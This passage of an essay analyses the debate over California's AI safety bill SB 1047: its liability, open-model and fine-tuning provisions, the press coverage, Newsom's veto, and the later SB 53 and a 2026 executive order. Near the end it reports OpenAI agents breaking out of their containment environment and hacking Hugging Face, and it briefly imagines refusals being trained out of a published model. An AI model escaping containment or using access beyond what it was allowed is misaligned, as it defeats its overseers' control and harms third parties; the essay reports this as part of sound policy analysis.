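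He had read Anthropic's proposal as making the safety plan decisive, so that a company whose plan was as good as its competitors' would have been largely safe from liability. In the final text, the quality of the plan, how faithfully the company followed it and how it compared with other companies' plans were all relevant but not conclusive, so a jury could still find a company with a good plan negligent.

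That makes liability less predictable, but not strict. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary negligence law works this way for everybody and weighs the burden of a precaution against its benefit. He saw only two alternatives, actual strict liability or a government checklist, and thought developers would like either less. Ball also misdescribed one of the harms. He wrote that critical harms included giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, something users could already trick nearly any model into doing. Under the clause, the instructions counted only if the attack killed many people or did $500 million of damage.

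Ball made a better case on the August panel, where he imagined a cyberattack in which investigators know that the attacker used GPT-4 but don't have the conversations. An ambitious prosecutor brings the case anyway. A single judge then has to decide what it means for a model to have "materially enabled" an attack, and that ruling could set the standard for the whole country. Calvin called the standard's vagueness both a bug and a feature, and answered that big cases have always shaped negligence law this way, with or without SB 1047.

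It was less clear how much the bill added to existing law. Mowshowitz told its critics that if a careless developer could already be sued, the bill could hardly threaten the industry, and that if a company's business depended on carelessness, it deserved to be threatened. Ball replied that nobody knew whether such lawsuits would succeed. Software makers rarely pay for the billions of dollars of damage that security flaws cause every year, partly because their licences disclaim liability. Courts might have treated AI the same way, and SB 1047 would have removed that possibility.

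Calvin pointed out that a licence binds only the person who accepts it, so a hacked bank that had never accepted it could still sue. He also cited the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma as evidence that courts find someone to hold responsible after a large enough disaster. He may have been right about disasters, but he agreed that few negligence suits against software developers had succeeded. Ball therefore had a fair point against supporters who spoke as if the bill only restated the law. Mowshowitz's own list of what the bill added supports Ball, since it includes a clear right for the Attorney General to sue and a written safety plan to use as evidence.

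### Open models in August

The two sides disagreed less about open models than their language suggested. In May, Ball had called the bill "a legislated gradual death of open source AI", though he said current open models would remain legal. Calvin agreed that at some level of capability, companies would have to stop publishing weights unless researchers found a way to make safeguards last. Mowshowitz accepted this too. He thought a company should not release a model's weights if doing so would negligently risk a catastrophe, and that if the rule hurt open models more than others, it would be because they were more dangerous.

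Ball also raised practical objections. Developers would have to report every year on their models' remaining risks, and he expected this to force open developers to state in writing that their models were less secure. This is plausible, but the Attorney General would have learned little from an accurate statement that published weights are harder to control. Ball also complained that the bill did not address safeguards that make a model perform worse. This objection is weak, because a court deciding whether a precaution was reasonable would consider the loss of performance.

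Labenz suggested on the August panel that the $10 million fine-tuning threshold was too high and unfair to Meta. Almost no fine-tuning job costs that much, so Meta would be responsible for nearly every modified copy of its future models. Ball guessed that Meta might respond by barring Californians from using those models. Calvin reminded him that Meta is based in California, and Ball said he had been "just transparently wrong".

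All four participants had some hope for a technical solution. Dan Hendrycks had recently worked on safeguards that resist removal by fine-tuning, and Newman said more research of this kind would be the best thing the bill could produce. Ball thought such safeguards might come close to a "silver bullet", because a developer that had used them would clearly have taken reasonable care. But he noted that they seemed to make models slightly less capable, and he was not confident that they would work well enough.

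### Known facts

The underlying disagreement was about timing. Ball wrote, "I believe public policy should react to known facts." He considered the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, to be some evidence, but not nearly enough. He argued that software had flourished because anyone could release it without permission and with little fear of lawsuits, and that a law weakening those conditions even slightly needed strong justification. He conceded that if AI did become as dangerous as the bill's supporters expected, the amended text would be "among the lightest touch ways" to deal with it, and he promised to update his views if evidence of that danger appeared.

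Mowshowitz answered that when a technology improves exponentially, a government can only act too early or too late. The leading companies expected AI that could match humans across most tasks within three to five years, or one to three generations of products. The slogan about exponentials would justify almost any early law, good or bad. He made a much better, narrower argument that SB 1047 was mainly a transparency bill, and that without something like it the public would not learn how dangerous the models were becoming. Ball wanted to wait for facts that the companies were best placed to collect and had no legal duty to publish.

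At the August panel, this became an argument about how governments behave. Calvin compared the situation to the discovery of a new virus that might become a pandemic, when it would be absurd to shut down society but sensible to start on a vaccine. Ball thought Congress would act quickly once a model did something frightening, and recalled how radically the government had moved when Covid arrived. Newman replied that the country had then failed to prepare for the next pandemic, even though preparation was cheap.

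Ball never said exactly what evidence would change his mind. He came closest when he asked whether capabilities would keep making huge leaps every 18 to 24 months for at least six years, which nobody could have confirmed before the damage was done. He was also less opposed to the substance of the bill than his essay suggested. He said on the panel that a simplified federal version could "basically get the job done for the next few years".

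By then, much of his objection was to California making the rules. He didn't think Texas would accept them, and he thought a state was the wrong level of government to handle secrets about weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better but had given up on Congress passing one soon. Calvin noted that Congress could override the state at any time.

### Motives

Ball wrote very differently that August in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the technology and politics site Pirate Wires. He blamed the bill on California legislators who wanted to regulate technology for the whole country, as Brussels does for Europe, and on the influence of Effective Altruists. Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Ball reported that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main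 funder, had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, which he said had drafted the bill "in all but name". Open Philanthropy had also given $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills.

The money and the Center's role were relevant, but a housing grant is weak evidence about Wiener's views on AI. Calvin had said in May that Wiener announced his interest in a bill before approaching the sponsors, and that Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Ball also claimed that almost every relevant party outside the movement opposed the bill, overlooking its two other sponsors.

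Mowshowitz complained in his *Guide* about people who attacked the bill's supporters instead of its contents, but he also accused the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta of leading a "deeply dishonest campaign" against it. His last round-up before the vote discussed OpenAI's four-page letter opposing SB 1047. As he read it, the letter's only concrete criticism was that AI safety should be a federal matter. He asked whether OpenAI would support an identical bill if Congress passed it, which was a fair test of its stated reason. OpenAI was meanwhile supporting another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated images, audio and video.

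The panel gave online commentators more credit. Calvin said that people on the internet had found problems the drafters had missed, and that some of the amendments were connected to their suggestions. He gave the $100 million floor as an example and singled out Charles Foster, a frequent commenter on Twitter. Ball, who opposed the bill, agreed that writers on Twitter and Substack had had "a real influence", and said that someone should write a story about it. When asked, he predicted that the legislature would pass the bill and the governor would veto it.

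## Press coverage, the veto and what the writers said later

Most people who heard about SB 1047 relied on journalists to explain it, rather than reading Ball's or Mowshowitz's analysis of its clauses. Journalists had a few paragraphs to explain the bill and often used an analogy.

### Cars, search engines and computer chips

Piper's Vox article, *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*, begins with a company that builds and sells an unusually dangerous car without any safety testing. If people die, the company will probably have to pay damages. Search engine makers are not liable in the same way. The *Columbia Journalism Review* summarised Piper's argument as a question of whether an AI assistant is more like the car or the search engine.

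The final bill partly answered this with its exception for publicly available information. A model that only did what a search engine does would have created no liability under the bill, while one that worked out a new attack for its user would have been more like the car.

In a July newsletter, Piper (2024) asked Wiener about critics' objections that nobody knew what an "unreasonable" risk was, that Meta might stop publishing its models out of caution, and that California had more pressing problems. She was sympathetic to the bill and told him that some objections rested on a misunderstanding of liability law, such as the complaint that the bill would be like holding engine makers responsible for car accidents. Wiener replied that engine makers already are responsible if they were negligent. He said he had never heard a rebuttal to the point that existing liability was much broader than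 anything in his bill. Ball offered a rebuttal the following month, arguing that such lawsuits against software companies rarely succeed.

Two of Wiener's other answers described his bill more favorably than its text justified, and Piper didn't challenge them. He said an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that developers didn't have to be able to shut down copies outside their possession, but Brookings later found that the June amendments had made this less clear. He also said that the original developer was no longer liable once someone had made "more than minimal changes" to a model. By then the bill set the threshold at an amount of retraining that would probably have cost tens of millions of dollars.

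In Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), published the day after the veto, Lee compared AI models with computer chips. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who fears that terrorists will use chips to detonate bombs, and so requires Intel and Motorola to test each new chip for dangerous uses. Lee thought this would be a mistake because the danger depends on the device that contains the chip. The same image sensor can go into a smartphone or a spy camera. He concluded that governments should regulate finished AI systems rather than the models inside them.

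Lee called SB 1047 "a light touch bill in some ways". He thought Wiener might have succeeded if he had limited it to proprietary models, since the big laboratories already took many of the precautions. His main objection was that the bill came "pretty close" to banning large open-weight models. He thought Meta's lawyers might have decided that releasing them was too risky.

Lee's point about open weights is sound, and the bill's supporters had largely conceded it. The chip analogy is weaker. A chip contributes no expertise to the design of a bomb, but a capable enough model might. The model's developer can test for that before anyone builds a product around it. One of Lee's readers made a related objection, that people can copy, alter and hide a published model, so rules for finished products may come too late. Lee wanted legislators to ask instead about self-driving cars, medical apps, fake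 nude images and biased hiring software. Those questions are reasonable but have little to do with the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about.

### Partisans and mistakes

Some coverage took sides openly. Garrison Lovely supported the bill and wrote about it as a contest between the industry and the public. In an August report, The Nation (2024) quoted him describing the tech community's response as "panicked". After the veto, he blamed an industry pressure campaign in Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), arguing that AI companies mainly wanted to avoid liability for harm. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* also criticized the veto.

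TIME's *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (2024), an essay published the day after the Assembly vote, called enacting the bill "a grave mistake". In July, Fortune had quoted Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissing a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things".

Some coverage also contained factual errors. CJR's August overview quoted a wide range of people, including a law professor who wanted stricter liability than the bill's. But it reported that the bill was on its way to the full Senate, which had already passed it in May. It also listed as a critical harm any act that causes death, injury or property damage and would be a crime if a human did it. This omitted the requirement of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Without that requirement, the bill would have covered a great many ordinary accidents.

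### Who read the newsletters

The newsletters' readings of the bill spread to the comments under Scott Aaronson's endorsement, where Aaron Roth said that he hadn't read the bill himself and was relying on Mowshowitz's post. Roth asked whether the $10 million rule for fine-tunes meant that an open-source developer had to assess every model that anyone could make with $9.9 million of further training. Another commenter, Nick Moran, read the text and found that the problem was wider, because changes other than fine-tuning, and combinations of a model with other software, had no cost limit.

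Aaronson replied that removing this part would gut the bill. He imagined a developer that discovers its model can help someone engineer a pandemic, trains it to refuse, and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day of computing, and a third starts the pandemic. Only the third wanted to kill anyone, but Aaronson thought the first two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He said the rule was meant to stop the first from publishing. Mowshowitz's guide deserves credit for including a serious objection to a bill he supported, though the exchange also shows the limits of relying on a summary.

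After the veto, the newsletter of Brian Chau, an opponent of the bill, *From the New World*, published a reading list called *Need to Know*. The list quoted Lee on the extreme fears of one of the bill's sponsors and put Ball's latest essay first under "What's Next for AI Regulation?" Aaronson and Chau each recommended writers on their own side. Such links are evidence that well-connected people found the newsletters useful, but they don't show how many people read them or changed their minds.

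Mowshowitz reported an informal survey in which only about 25 percent were confident that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered. In fact, only the legislature could have lowered it. The survey suggests that the guides left many people confused, though it can't tell us much about the wider public. The confusion was understandable, since a state agency could have changed the separate threshold for computing operations, but supporters had been citing the $100 million floor all summer.

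### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, as Ball had predicted. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz reprinted the governor's message in full and answered it paragraph by paragraph.

Newsom gave two main reasons for the veto. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions".

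The second reason resembles Jeremy Howard's earlier case for regulating deployment, which Lee also made the next day. Mowshowitz answered, correctly, that the bill's text did not restrict functions. It required a developer to decide whether a model was safe to release, whatever customers later did with it. He argued that regulating by function would instead be the approach that burdened basic uses.

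Newsom's first reason had played little part in the argument between Ball and Mowshowitz, and it looks odd given the bill's history. The first draft's benchmark clause had covered some cheaper models, but legislators removed it in June after critics called it a threat to startups. Newsom was therefore criticising the bill for a gap that concessions to its opponents had widened. Even the old clause, though, might have missed a small model that was dangerous in only one specialised field.

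Newsom did not mention open models in the veto message, although a few days earlier he had worried aloud about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also left out liability, fine-tuned copies and the risk that interest groups would capture a regulator. Those subjects made up most of Ball's case.

Newsom contradicted Ball on two important points. Ball wanted policy to react to known facts and thought a state should not be making it, but Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His demand for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" was closer to Ball's view. He also wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, though Mowshowitz pointed out that this was the main requirement of the bill.

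### Why Newsom vetoed it

Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation for the veto. Senator Wiener's office complained in a statement that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Piper wrote on Twitter that there were reasonable arguments for and against SB 1047 but that Newsom's was not one of them, and that he was "in the pocket of lobbyists". Mowshowitz offered three explanations, which could all be true: Newsom worried about the effect on industry, the industry's lobbying worked, or he did what he thought would help him run for president. Mowshowitz allowed that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful, and didn't believe that a more comprehensive bill would have had a better chance.

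The governor's "chilling effect" remark contradicts his veto message. This is good evidence that he did not give his whole reason in the message, but it doesn't show what the real reason was. Nobody disputes that companies lobbied hard, but supporters lobbied too, and a governor who sincerely feared for open-source developers would probably have made the same remark and the same decision. Lee thought the concern about open models had influenced the governor.

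In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball called the veto wise because the bill was "biting off more than it could chew", which was his own reason rather than Newsom's. He complained that the public had barely discussed whole provisions, such as the identity checks for data-centre customers. He took seriously Newsom's stated intention to regulate AI more, and noted that Newsom, by his own count, had signed 17 other AI bills that session. On Twitter, Ball guessed that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond teased Ball for taking the governor at his word about regulation but not about the timing.

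If Newsom did want a quiet veto, the bill's popularity in polls may explain why. The polling group AIPI had found strong support for SB 1047, but critics had accused the group of using loaded wording. Ball worked with AIPI on a more neutral version that presented the arguments in random order. Mowshowitz reported that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it in the new poll, compared with 59 and 20 percent before. Ball deserves credit for helping to run a test that went against his side. He said voters' preferences shouldn't decide whether a bill is good, and Mowshowitz agreed that most voters had hardly thought about this one.

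Mowshowitz also looked at share prices to see whether the bill had threatened the industry. On 17 September, after the governor's "chilling effect" comments, traders on the betting site Polymarket cut the odds that SB 1047 would become law from 46 percent to 20. He saw no corresponding movement in big technology companies' shares, and no major movement after the veto either. He concluded that investors did not expect the bill to have a substantial effect.

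The test is clever, but it can reliably detect only large effects. If the law would have reduced Nvidia's value by 1 percent, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about a quarter of 1 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. A 10 percent effect should have moved the price by 2.6 percent, which would be easier to see. The test is therefore evidence against the most alarming predictions about the industry as a whole. It provides little evidence about small companies or volunteers who build on open models, since they have no share price.

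### Rules for uses

Ball and Mowshowitz had disagreed about SB 1047, but after the veto both thought that the approach Newsom seemed to favour, rules for particular uses of AI, would be worse than the bill.

Ball thought such rules start with "high stakes" decisions and spread to everything valuable. His example was "critical infrastructure", which in American policy includes casinos and ballparks. He asked readers to imagine filing paperwork with the government each time they wanted to do something new with a computer. He said California's state contractors already faced something similar, because an order from Newsom required them to document all their uses of generative AI.

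Mowshowitz praised this passage and repeated his objection from May that use-based rules would not even prevent catastrophes, since terrorists would ignore them. He predicted that the people celebrating the veto would regret it and that the next bill would come back "wrong", with a growing list of absolute requirements for small companies as well as large ones. He pointed to AB 2013, which Newsom had just signed, as an early sign. That law requires developers of any size to publish information about their training data, with no exception for open models.

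Ball was worried that some supporters of SB 1047 were talking about joining forces with unions and campaigners against disinformation to pass a much broader bill. He asked them not to, and proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. He thought serious work on any one of them would produce "something sensible".

### SB 53

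Later events were closer to Ball's proposal than to Mowshowitz's prediction. Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

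Ball had by then worked as an AI policy adviser in the White House and left. He had also written a paper in 2025 with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan about regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of using each model's size to decide what the law covers. SB 53 partly took this approach by requiring safety reports from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Ball called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, published before Newsom signed the bill.

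This was a smaller change of mind than it may seem. Ball had supported reporting requirements for frontier models since February 2024, and SB 53 left out most of what he had attacked in SB 1047, including the duty of reasonable care and the responsibility for other people's fine-tunes.

SB 53 complicates Mowshowitz's claim that SB 1047 was the best light-touch bill on offer. It came a year later and was lighter, which favors it for anyone who mainly wanted a light touch. It still regulated powerful models and the companies that build them, and was not the list of forbidden uses he had feared. But it looks weaker to someone who wanted protection from catastrophe, because it had no shutdown requirement or compulsory audits.

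### The "kill switch" returns

In 2026 some of the dangers that critics had called hypothetical began to happen, on a smaller scale than the bill's worst cases. OpenAI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

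SB 1047 might not have covered the hack either. Under its final text, a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, was a reportable incident only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could have argued over whether breaking into another company's systems met that condition.

Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the "kill switch". But the order only asked experts to consider a shutoff and did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

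Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, listed the laws in place that November. Set beside SB 1047, they show which parts of the bill had come back:

| Provision | SB 1047 | California law, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required by SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Required | Required by SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included in SB 53 |
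| Outside audits | Required every year | Voluntary, under SB 813 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Under study |
| Safety standard before release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |

The order fits another of Mowshowitz's predictions better. In his response to the veto, he listed "particular AI incidents" among the things that might shift Newsom's political incentives and change his mind. The order also fits Ball's principle that policy should wait for known facts, though Newsom had such facts only after the agents had carried out the hack.
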